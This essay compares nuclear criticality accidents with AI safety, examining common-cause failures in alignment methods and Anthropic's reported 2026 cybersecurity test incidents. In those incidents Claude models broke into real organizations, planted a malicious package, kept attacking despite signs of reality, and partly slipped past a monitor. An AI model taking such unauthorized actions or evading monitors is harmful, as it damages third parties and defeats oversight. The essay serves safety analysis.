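In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The plane had three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps and fluid, but shrapnel cut all three and left the crew without normal controls. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several parts that seemed independent.

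A second barrier can lose most of its benefit if even a small share of failures have a cause that disables both barriers. Suppose each barrier fails 1 percent of the times it is needed, and some of those failures have a shared cause. The next table gives the chance that both fail.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both barriers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 percent | about 1 in 5,000 |
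| 10 percent | about 1 in 900 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

If 10 percent of failures have a common cause that would also disable a third barrier, adding that barrier lowers the chance that every barrier fails only from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,000. Removing the common cause would lower it much more.

### Do alignment methods fail together?

AI developers also combine several protections, a strategy known as defense in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether those protections would fail under the same conditions. In their example, each of ten protections has a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the protections always fail together.

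Dung and Mai judge seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Five of the methods fit, more or less easily, into the way companies build models today:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback uses another model's ratings, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
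- Debate has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

The table shows whether each condition could defeat the method.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept extra cost or lower performance | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
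| AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models learn early to fake good behavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging work is hardly easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lessons from alignment training carry over in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

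The same five conditions could defeat human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training. All three methods adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and depend on somebody being able to judge its work. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only the last condition could defeat both. But Dung and Mai knew of no leading general-purpose model trained through debate.

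The remaining two methods have the fewest weaknesses but require the largest sacrifices in capability, speed or money, so a company in a race has little reason to choose either. "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Iterated amplification is slow and expensive because it relies on people to break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems.

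The table records the judgments of Dung and Mai, who call their analysis exploratory. Two methods with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions, so the overlap doesn't give the probability that they fail together. But the overlap does suggest that a developer who uses all three feedback methods has far fewer than three independent layers. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently from the methods it covers.

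### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Accidents in 2026 show how apparently separate barriers can depend on one another. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left the internet connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organizations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in another test by the same company.

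| Barrier | What happened to it | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Missing | Correct setup by two companies |
| Prompt that described a simulation | Became misleading | Isolation |
| Safeguards against misuse | Off, so that the test could measure full ability | Isolation, which was supposed to make this safe |
| The model's own restraint | Failed in most of the runs | Training, and partly the prompt |
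| Review of test records | Found the problem months later | Somebody deciding to look |

Isolation had the same role as shielding under ANSI/ANS-8.10, which lets a plant rely on one contingency only while nobody is behind the shield. Anthropic acknowledges that running models without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Nobody noticed that the test environment was open. This single misconfiguration removed both the isolation and the justification for leaving the safeguards off, and it made the prompt false.

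The model's restraint was the only remaining barrier that might have been independent when the attacks began. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models arguably had good reason to believe the prompt. If that is right, the misconfiguration also explains why the model's restraint failed.

By September Anthropic had changed its view. Its researchers reran the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

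The September account is better supported, and it means the model had a fault of its own. But the fault wasn't independent of the misconfiguration, which had put the model in the kind of situation where its judgment was worst. Another model stopped after identifying its target as real, but when researchers reran it from various points in the attack, it usually continued.

Part of the fault may come from a training choice. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 on extra exercises that rewarded it for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. It released a version trained without them because staff found that version more usable, and it now considers the choice a mistake. Dung and Mai's first condition, unwillingness to accept added expense or other drawbacks, can therefore weaken ordinary training methods too.

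The accidents also illustrate that two failures are "concurrent" if the second happens before the first is corrected. The earliest known incident dates from January, and neither company noticed the open connection until July. During those months, a model had another chance to cause the second failure in each affected test. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

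Anthropic later tested whether a monitor that reviews records after the fact would have caught the Mythos 5 attack. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning wrongly treated everything as simulated and the monitor relied on the same error. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 percent.

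### Failure rates for AI safeguards

A developer needs to know how often a failure happens before calling it unlikely. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six with unauthorized access to real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate is low mostly because models rarely had both an open connection and a task they couldn't complete as intended.

For a second barrier, what matters is how often it fails once the first has failed:

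chance of an accident = chance that the first barrier fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

Anthropic estimated the second factor by simulating the test with the intended solution impossible to reach. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent, respectively. All of these failures are too frequent to count as unlikely under the NRC's definition.

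The percentages may be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. The models were also right that the environment was simulated, and they might be more or less careful when the consequences are real.

The results also vary greatly between situations. Mythos 5.1, which took harmful actions in a third of the runs in that scenario, made no attempt to break out of its test environment in a set of coding tasks. A safety analyst therefore cannot look up a single failure rate for the model, as they might for a valve. Even 150 runs without a failure would show only that the rate in the scenario tested is probably below 2 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

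### A list of what can go wrong

A developer also needs a list of credible events, and nuclear engineers have learned to worry more about events missing from the list than about calculation errors. *Discussion of Contingencies*, another part of DOE's 1999 review guide, quotes the ANS standard as attributing past industrial accidents to conditions that nobody had anticipated, and none to a faulty calculation of k.

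Some of these conditions are counterintuitive. Flooding can make a group of closely packed containers go critical, but Thomas points out that draining a flooded group can too, because the water had been absorbing neutrons that would otherwise pass between the containers.

Anthropic's list had a similar gap. Before releasing its models, the company had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain. A list that covered only misconfigured connections would also be incomplete. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorized actions.

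A nuclear analyst can list possible failures by working through the few properties that affect k, the neutron multiplication factor. AI developers can collect past incidents and invent new scenarios, but they can't show that they have covered every important case.

### Systems that respond to barriers

Unlike uranium, a capable AI system may look for a way around a barrier, so the failures of separate barriers may not be independent. If a model gets past one barrier because it persists in trying to finish its task, the same persistence will lead it to test the next one.

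The NRC lets analysts exclude a sequence of many unlikely human errors "for which there is no reason or motive". This is reasonable for a plant, where no honest worker would want to overload a vessel four times. But an AI system with a task can have a reason to take every step in a long and unusual sequence. In the most serious of the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 worked through a series of obstacles that it would have been very unlikely to get past by accident.

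Repeated attempts also weaken a barrier that looks strong. If a filter blocks 99 percent of harmful actions and a model can make 100 different attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. Stopping the model after three attempts would reduce the chance to 3 percent. These figures assume that each attempt has the same chance of success. A system that learns from being blocked would succeed more often.

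Anthropic replayed the incidents with a filter from its coding product, which blocks dangerous actions before they happen and asks the user what to do after three blocks in a row. The filter would have stopped 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions. After a block, the model often tried something similar and was blocked again, but Anthropic saw only simple changes of approach and no sophisticated attack on the filter. It also found no sign in the incidents that the models had coordinated with one another or tried to hide what they did.

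So far, the models have behaved more like a persistent leak than an intelligent opponent. A safety case shouldn't depend on this continuing, because Anthropic expects that more capable models may learn to get around its monitors or behave better when they recognize a test.

### Separately built checks

Developers can reduce common causes even if they can't eliminate them. The NRC, like its Canadian counterpart, prefers equipment to procedures, and it prefers passive equipment, such as a vessel of safe shape, to devices that have to act. In an AI test, the closest equivalent to the vessel would be a machine with no physical network connection. A filter that blocks actions is an active device, and a sentence in the prompt is a procedure, because it works only if the model follows it. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

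Checks work better together if they use different information. The monitor that didn't see Mythos 5's reasoning was far more useful because that reasoning couldn't mislead it. However, the coding filter would have blocked only 7 percent of the actions in the incident where the model eventually stopped. Anthropic suspects the attack looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which the filter had instructions to allow. A description of the situation can therefore mislead a check even if the check doesn't see the model's reasoning.

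Using different designers also helps, but according to *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, separately designed programs or different data typically add only limited independence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says proof that a nuclear plant's computer-based safety systems have no common-cause failures is still under discussion. Two monitors built on versions of the same AI model, by the same company and with similar training data, are likely to have more in common than two control programs written by rival suppliers.

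Outside organizations provide more separation. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, which automatically removed it in less than an hour. The library's operators had built their security system without knowing about Anthropic's test, so the false description in the prompt couldn't affect it. But 15 systems had already installed the program. One was a security company's scanner, which gave the model a way into that company. The first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

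An outside check is most useful if it acts before the harm and doesn't rely on the developer's account of events. For example, the developer's own software could limit the computing power that AI agents use for research, while the owner of the data center separately measured how much electricity and chip time the agents' machines used. An error in the developer's software, or an AI system that altered it, would not affect the owner's measurements. The arrangement would fail if both companies used the same AI agents to maintain their systems.

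## What the criticality accidents show

Engineers can check whether safeguards are as independent as they look by studying accidents in which several failed. The fullest collection is the 2000 Los Alamos review by McLaughlin and colleagues, which describes 60 accidental chain reactions. In 38 of them, people were running a reactor or an experiment and often meant to come close to criticality. The other 22 were process accidents, in plants where k should have stayed well below 1.

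### The 22 process accidents

Nine people died in the process accidents, all within about a meter of the vessel, according to *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), from the Education Committee of the American Nuclear Society's criticality safety division. Of the 22 accidents, 21 involved solutions or slurries and one involved plutonium metal. None involved powder, and none happened in storage or transport. Liquids are hard to control because they can leak from a narrow tank into a wider one, as Douglas Bowen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory explains in the society's *ANS hosts webinar on criticality safety standards* (2026).

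The accidents cluster in a few years.

| Period | Russia | United States | Britain and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1956 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1957–1965 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 1966–1999 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that each of the two large nuclear powers had about one criticality accident a year around 1960 and about one every ten years afterwards. The later rate fits only Russia. Worldwide, the six accidents after 1965 average one every five or six years.

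Every process accident had several causes. None resulted from equipment failure alone, and none resulted from a criticality analyst's faulty calculation. The accidents also revealed no new physics. To check this, McLaughlin and colleagues converted the reported mass, volume and shape of the material into an equivalent sphere and compared it with measured critical masses. Of the 21 accidents they could check this way, 18 agreed well. In the other three, the reported mass looked slightly too small. Neutron reflection or uncertain records could explain the difference.

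The finding about calculations applies only to the process plants. In April 1952, a Los Alamos team assembled 11 plates of enriched uranium, 92 kilograms in all, after two people had independently made a mistake in the arithmetic. The laboratory's rules required a graph of 1/M, which would have shown the danger, but nobody had drawn one. The team was far enough away to escape harm. Having two people agree on a number gives less protection than it seems to if both can make the same mistake.

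### Slotin's screwdriver

Louis Slotin's accident, one of the 38 in reactors and experiments, happened on May 21, 1946, while he was showing several people how to bring a metal assembly close to criticality. The core was a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere, surrounded by a beryllium reflector shell in two halves. Slotin held the upper half with his thumb in a hole at the top. One edge touched the lower half, and the tip of a screwdriver under the opposite edge kept the gap open.

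The upper half slipped and the gap closed. Slotin probably pulled the shell away in less than half a second, but he received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. Without treatment, a dose of 400 to 500 rem kills about half the people who receive it. The seven others in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

An earlier accident with the same plutonium, in August 1945, killed an experimenter who was working alone. He was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around the plutonium when his neutron counters showed that the next brick would make the assembly supercritical. As he drew his hand back, he dropped the brick onto the center of the stack, and he died 28 days later.

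Both men understood the physics, and the second knew about the first man's accident. Their method required them to keep their hands steady, because any slip moved the reflector closer to the core. If a machine had raised the reflector from below, a slip would have let it fall away from the core.

The Los Alamos paper *Critical experiment accidents* (2011) observes that analysts have put less effort into learning from accidents in critical experiments than from process accidents. AI developers may have more to learn from the experiment accidents because, like the experimenters, they work near a threshold on purpose.

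### A leak at Y-12

On June 16, 1958, staff at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge were restarting a building that had been shut down for several days for a uranium inventory. One wing was already running. In another, operators still had to test three newly cleaned storage vessels for leaks by filling them with water. Each vessel was a pipe 12.7 centimeters wide, too narrow for the plant's solutions to go critical inside.

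During the night, uranium solution from the running wing began to leak through a valve into one of the pipes. The night supervisor twice found solution in a nearby glass tube and had a second leaking valve closed. The log had no entry about the leak, and accounts differ on whether the night supervisor told the next shift about it. A day supervisor, knowing that the vessels were clean and the wing was idle, saw no need to check the level gauges. An operator fully closed the first valve at about 1:30 p.m., but by then solution had been collecting for hours.

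Shortly before 2 p.m., the operators drained the vessels into a 208-liter drum. They expected water, but the uranium solution came out first. It formed a pool 23 centimeters deep and 55 centimeters across, containing 2.1 kilograms of uranium-235. An operator with six years' experience was watching for anything unusual but missed the yellow liquid. He noticed yellow-brown fumes, stepped away and saw a blue flash.

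The water that followed raised k for about 11 minutes, then diluted the solution until the reaction stopped. Eight people received doses of between 29 and 461 rem. None died soon afterwards, and McLaughlin and colleagues credit the prompt evacuation with saving at least one life. The plant was running again within three days.

The narrow pipes worked as their designers intended, but the danger was in the drum, which they did not protect.

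### The wrong bottle at Wood River Junction

The United Nuclear plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, recovered highly enriched uranium from scrap. It opened in March 1964 and soon had trouble with a cleaning solvent. The designers had expected charges of solvent to last at least six months, but each lasted about a week and picked up traces of uranium. Operators recovered this uranium by a slow process, shaking the solvent with sodium carbonate in bottles 12.7 centimeters wide.

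On July 16, a supervisor let an operator wash the solvent in a mixing tank 46 centimeters wide instead, as long as the uranium concentration stayed below 800 parts per million. One other operator, on a different shift, learned of the new method. The plant's license didn't cover washing the solvent by any method.

A week later, staff cleared a blocked pipe and drained a much stronger solution, with 256 grams of uranium per liter, into identical bottles. They labeled the bottles correctly. The following evening, an operator asked whether he should wash some solvent. His supervisor told him it wasn't necessary, but he went ahead, took one of the strong bottles by mistake and poured it into the tank. It held more than 200 times as much uranium as a bottle of solvent at the permitted limit. He received about 10,000 rad and died 49 hours later. (The rad measures the radiation energy that the body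 absorbs. For gamma rays, one rad is about one rem.)

An hour and a half after the accident, the plant superintendent and the shift supervisor went in to drain the tank. The superintendent switched off the stirrer. As the spinning liquid settled, it took on a more compact shape and the chain reaction started again. Neither man noticed, because the first alarm was still sounding. Investigators discovered the second reaction only when the two men's doses, about 60 and 100 rad, were too high to explain otherwise.

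The regulator had not visited the plant in the 131 days since it opened.

### Seven batches at Tokai-mura

JCO, a Japanese fuel company, usually handled uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. In September 1999, its plant at Tokai-mura was filling an order for 16.8 kilograms of uranium at 18.8 percent for an experimental reactor. At that enrichment, the limit was 2.4 kilograms of uranium per batch. Such a batch contains 0.45 kilograms of uranium-235, below the 0.76 kilograms that is safe in a solution of any shape. The license also required workers to keep the dissolved uranium in narrow columns.

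The company's instructions had already departed from the license by letting workers dissolve the uranium in steel buckets, which saved about an hour. The three operators went further and poured the solution through a funnel into a precipitation tank 45 centimeters wide. The tank had a stirrer and was easier to empty than the columns, whose tap was only about 10 centimeters above the floor, making it awkward to fill the product containers. They added four batches on September 29 and two more the next morning. The chain reaction began when they had poured nearly all of the seventh.

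Each batch met the 2.4-kilogram limit, but together the batches put 3.1 kilograms of uranium-235 in one tank. The operator holding the funnel died 82 days later, and the one pouring died 210 days later. The higher of their doses was 16 to 20 gray-equivalent, comparable to 1,600 to 2,000 rad of gamma rays.

The NRC (2000) traced the causes beyond the three operators. JCO had lost business to foreign competitors and laid off about a third of its staff, then came under pressure to deliver this order on time. Its manufacturing and quality divisions had approved the altered procedure without the safety division. Company spokesmen told the press that JCO hadn't submitted the procedure to the regulator because the regulator would have rejected it. The plant hadn't run the process for about three years, and two of the operators had never done it before.

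In its licensing review, the regulator had found "no possibility" of a criticality accident from malfunctions or other failures. As a result, the plant had no criticality alarm, and its workers were not required to have training in criticality. Inspectors had not visited since 1992. After a fire and explosion at another nuclear plant nearby in 1997, the regulator considered inspecting JCO but decided against it because the company had reported no incidents.

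The same belief slowed the response. The reaction began at about 10:35 a.m., but several people at a nearby lumber yard heard nothing about evacuating until about 3 p.m. To stop the reaction, workers had to drain a cooling jacket around the tank, because the water in it was reflecting neutrons back into the solution. The Japan Times' *Causes of Tokai disaster not so simple* (1999) reports that the drainage controls were stuck, so workers had to smash a valve and force the water out with argon gas. They finished about 20 hours after the reaction began. The emergency plan hadn't mentioned criticality accidents, although the newspaper counted 20 earlier ones abroad.

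The next table compares the three solution accidents with the limits on controlled parameters given earlier for uranium-235 in fluoride solution. In each case, meeting any one of the limits would have prevented the accident.

| | Mass of uranium-235 | Width of vessel | Uranium-235 per liter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.76 kg | 13.7 cm | 11.6 g |
| Y-12 | 2.1 kg | 55 cm | 38 g |
| Wood River Junction | 2.6 kg | 46 cm | 51 g |
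| Tokai-mura | 3.1 kg | 45 cm | 69 g |

All three accidents broke every limit, and by a wide margin. A somewhat larger subcritical margin would have made no difference.

In the 2026 webinar, Bowen attributes all 22 process accidents to human error. That description fits if it includes errors by managers and regulators. At Tokai-mura, people who never touched the tank had removed most of the protection before the operators arrived.

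### Two accidents at Mayak

An accident at the Mayak plant in the Urals on April 21, 1957, is more troubling because the operator followed the procedures. The limit was 800 grams of highly enriched uranium per batch. After each batch, staff compared the amount of uranium that went in with the amount that came out, and they could start the next batch if the difference was under 5 percent. A loss of 39 grams from an 800-gram batch would pass this check, but 79 such losses add up to about 3.1 kilograms.

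That is roughly how much had collected in a vessel below the filter, partly as a thin, hard crust and partly as loose flakes. Nobody was tracking the total, and the vessel was hard to see into. Two months earlier, the plant had switched from scraping its vessels clean to rinsing them with acid, to reduce contamination and lost time. The operator received about 3,000 rad and died 12 days later.

Because of the accident, Mayak began measuring critical masses itself. On January 2, 1958, its experimenters had finished a measurement and were draining the solution into small, safely shaped bottles. The written procedure required them to drain all of it this way, but to save time they unbolted the large tank, and three of them lifted it to pour out the rest. Their bodies reflected neutrons and the tilting changed the liquid's shape, which together set off a chain reaction. The three died within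 a week, and a colleague standing 2.5 meters away later lost her sight.

A program meant to make the plant safer had killed more people than the accident that prompted it. Similarly, Anthropic's misconfigured tests exposed other organizations to the danger the company was trying to measure.

### Why accidents became rarer

Vessel shape probably made the largest difference. Before 1953, nearly all process vessels in Russia were wide, because wide vessels held more and raised production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them with vessels of a safe shape.

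Los Alamos could have replaced the wide tanks in its plutonium recovery area sooner than it did. When its criticality committee reviewed the area in late 1958, the laboratory was planning to switch to narrow pipes. It expected the change to take six to eight months and considered its procedures good enough until then, because they alone had prevented accidents there for more than seven years. About a month later, on December 30, an operator switched on a stirrer in one of the tanks. Plutonium that should have gone elsewhere had collected in a layer of solvent, and the stirrer made the layer thick enough to go critical. The operator died 36 hours later. With work stopped, the laboratory installed the new pipes in about six weeks.

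Companies and governments also hired specialists. When Mayak had the first known process accident, in 1953, its only criticality support was one part-time physicist. The two operators had no training in criticality. They saw the solution foam and felt the vessel heat up, but didn't realize what had happened and told nobody. An investigation began only when one of them fell ill two days later. In the following decade, managers in both countries began assigning staff to criticality alone, and experimenters published tables of critical masses that plant designers could use.

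Standards turned this knowledge into common rules. Bowen's *Domestic and International Consensus Standards for Nuclear Criticality Safety* says the United States approved its first in 1964 and calls standards crucial to the lower accident rate. They can't fully explain the decline, because the Russian rate fell at about the same time without the American standard. Both countries made several changes within a few years of each other, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

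Less pressure to produce may also have helped. McLaughlin and colleagues note that most of the accidents happened in the peak production years of the Cold War, when output seemed to matter more than almost anything else. A count of accidents per year doesn't adjust for how much uranium and plutonium the plants handled.

Companies have also faced heavier consequences for accidents over time. Y-12 lost three days of operation after its 1958 accident. The NCSD Education Committee reports that accidents since the mid-1970s have led to long shutdowns and some permanent closures. JCO lost its license and, according to news reports cited by the NRC, expected to pay at least $93 million in compensation.

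### The record since 1999

Bowen's total was still 22 in early 2026, with no process accidents since Tokai-mura in 1999. If accidents happened at random at the 1966–1999 rate, the chance of 26 years without one would be about 1 percent. At the review's rounder figure of one every ten years, it would be about 7 percent. The rate has therefore probably fallen again since Tokai-mura, unless some accidents remain secret.

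Plants still exceed their limits. In August 2017, a casting crew at Los Alamos put a grapefruit-sized shell for a weapon part in the wrong place, leaving too much material in one location. Workers discovered the mistake three days later when they moved the shell again, but did not report it properly, according to the Associated Press' *Oversight panel*.

The best recent evidence comes from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites. In March, it reported that two containers had arrived at a glovebox at the same time and pushed it over its posted mass limit (DNFSB, 2026). In June, it reported another overloaded glovebox (DNFSB, 2026). Specialists found that the amount was above the posted limit but still within the analyzed limit, so the plant's rules didn't count it as an infraction.

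In a third case, the limit was 6.6 liters of solution in a glovebox and 2.2 liters in any one container. Workers on a training exercise found 6.62 liters in total and a container with a volume of 2.84 liters. According to the DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026), the condition had lasted about two months. Earlier inspections had overlooked a bottle of cleaning solution and counted some small vials without the larger container around them. The laboratory put the case in its lowest risk category, but inspections had repeatedly missed it, much as the checks at Mayak had missed the crust.

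Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory in California, also had trouble correcting its mistakes. It had four criticality infractions in the 2024 fiscal year. Two were almost identical because managers hadn't fixed the cause of the first, according to the Department of Energy's *2024 Annual Metrics Report to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The laboratory rated its criticality program "Excellent" by its own measures. The department's local office was tracking many more problems than those measures included, and it lowered its grade for the program from "Excellent" to "Good".

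Oversight is under strain while the work is speeding up. In May 2026, the federal office that supervises Los Alamos had about 75 percent of its planned staff, and the plan didn't allow for the faster pace. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says* counts 249 weekly reports from the board's inspectors in a year when the board was waiting for new members. In July, Nuclear Newswire's *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026) quoted the board's concern that sites were restricting its access just as production rose considerably. This doesn't mean that an accident is close, but McLaughlin and colleagues also attribute the cluster of accidents around 1960 to rising production with too little attention to safety.

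These reports cover US weapons sites only, so they don't show how often plants elsewhere come near an accident.

### What carries over to AI limits

People in these plants exceeded limits that were well below the danger point, and they did it to save an hour, finish an order or avoid using a low tap. These motives aren't specific to uranium work. An AI company with a rival a few months behind has at least as much reason to take shortcuts as JCO had.

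A limit on AI feedback could also fail the way JCO's did, by applying to the wrong unit. JCO's limit of 2.4 kilograms applied to each batch, but the danger depended on the total in one tank. If a regulator limited the computing power that AI agents may use on any one research project, a company could run seven projects, each within the limit, and put all the results into the same model.

Small changes could accumulate unnoticed, as they did at Mayak. If a developer had to report only updates that raised software efficiency by more than 5 percent, it could double the software's efficiency through 35 updates of 2 percent each without filing a report. A reporting rule based on the size of each update therefore also needs a threshold for the cumulative gain.

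The 1997 decision not to inspect JCO is a warning against treating a lack of reported trouble as proof of safety, since a company may have stopped looking for it. Los Alamos made a similar mistake when it took seven good years as evidence that the old tanks could wait.

The accidents show how plants failed to stay within known limits, so they don't help anyone decide where an AI limit should be. In all but a few of the 22 process accidents, investigators could compare the material with measured critical masses and show why it went critical. AI developers would have to find the limit as well as stay below it.

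### Could AI developers learn from small accidents?

Criticality accidents are small. Slotin's accident released about 100 kilojoules, roughly enough to bring a mug of water to a boil. None of the process accidents damaged the equipment. Even at Tokai-mura, where about 200 residents had to leave their homes, no resident received more than 25 millisieverts (2.5 rem).

Because the harm was local, the industry could learn from repeated accidents. Sixteen process accidents had happened by the end of 1965, when the rate began to fall. If a self-sustaining AI loop produced systems that nobody could control, the first accident might leave no chance to learn and try again. Criticality accidents also tend to be self-limiting, and no one has shown that AI feedback is.

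One reply is that AI incidents have also been limited so far. Anthropic's misconfigured tests affected a handful of organizations, and the company published a detailed account. It also told investors that it had missed an acceleration in its own progress. If every developer disclosed such problems, the field could build a record like the Los Alamos review before anything irreversible happened.

This reply is convincing for safeguards such as isolation and monitoring, because a small containment failure can have the same causes as a large one. It is less convincing for the feedback loop itself. The process accidents ranged from about 10¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁹ fissions, and even the smallest was an uncontrolled chain reaction. An AI system breaking out of a test, by contrast, isn't a small version of runaway self-improvement. The closest case so far is an acceleration that a company noticed late, and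 nobody can say how near it came to a threshold.

Developers could let a set of small, isolated models improve one another and publish how quickly the gains grew or faded, much as French researchers deliberately reproduced solution accidents behind shielding. The deaths at Mayak in 1958 are a reason to plan the end of such an experiment as carefully as the beginning, because they happened while the team was clearing up after a successful measurement.

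### What an AI accident record lacks

McLaughlin and colleagues could check every account against physics because investigators had recorded the mass, volume and shape of the material. There are no agreed equivalent measurements for feedback in AI incidents. Useful ones might include the computing power that AI agents were using for research, the gain over the previous model, and the time between a failure and its discovery. Even then, reviewers would have no theory for checking whether the figures were consistent with one another.

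Accident records can also be incomplete. The 1989 edition of the review described only eight process accidents. The 2000 edition added 13 in Russia, after American and Russian scientists had begun to cooperate. During the Cold War, each side had repeated mistakes that the other had already made. AI companies are also rivals, and in the cases described so far, the company involved mostly decided what outsiders could read. METR's assessment of Anthropic is more independent, but Anthropic could still redact evidence.

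A record should also include near misses. The DNFSB reported that a limit had been exceeded by 0.02 liters, although nobody was harmed, and it published the limit, how long the problem lasted and why inspectors overlooked it. An AI company would have to be similarly precise in reporting that its agents had used slightly more computing power than a rule allowed. AI developers could improve on the nuclear plants' records by including failure rates. Anthropic counted its test runs, so a failure rate per run can be calculated, but nobody knows how many times workers have poured uranium solution from one vessel into another.

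People will report near misses only if they expect fair treatment. McLaughlin and colleagues describe a fatal accident in which a supervisor improvised, overeager to bring the process back within its limits before management found out. They recommend rules that err on the side of "learning more, not punishing more". Following that advice is harder for AI companies if a report can frighten investors or give a rival an advantage.

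The nuclear record also grew slowly. The full review appeared 47 years after the first process accident, but the delay barely reduced its usefulness because the properties of uranium hadn't changed. AI developers may build several generations of models in a year, so an account that takes even one year to publish could describe systems that are no longer in use.
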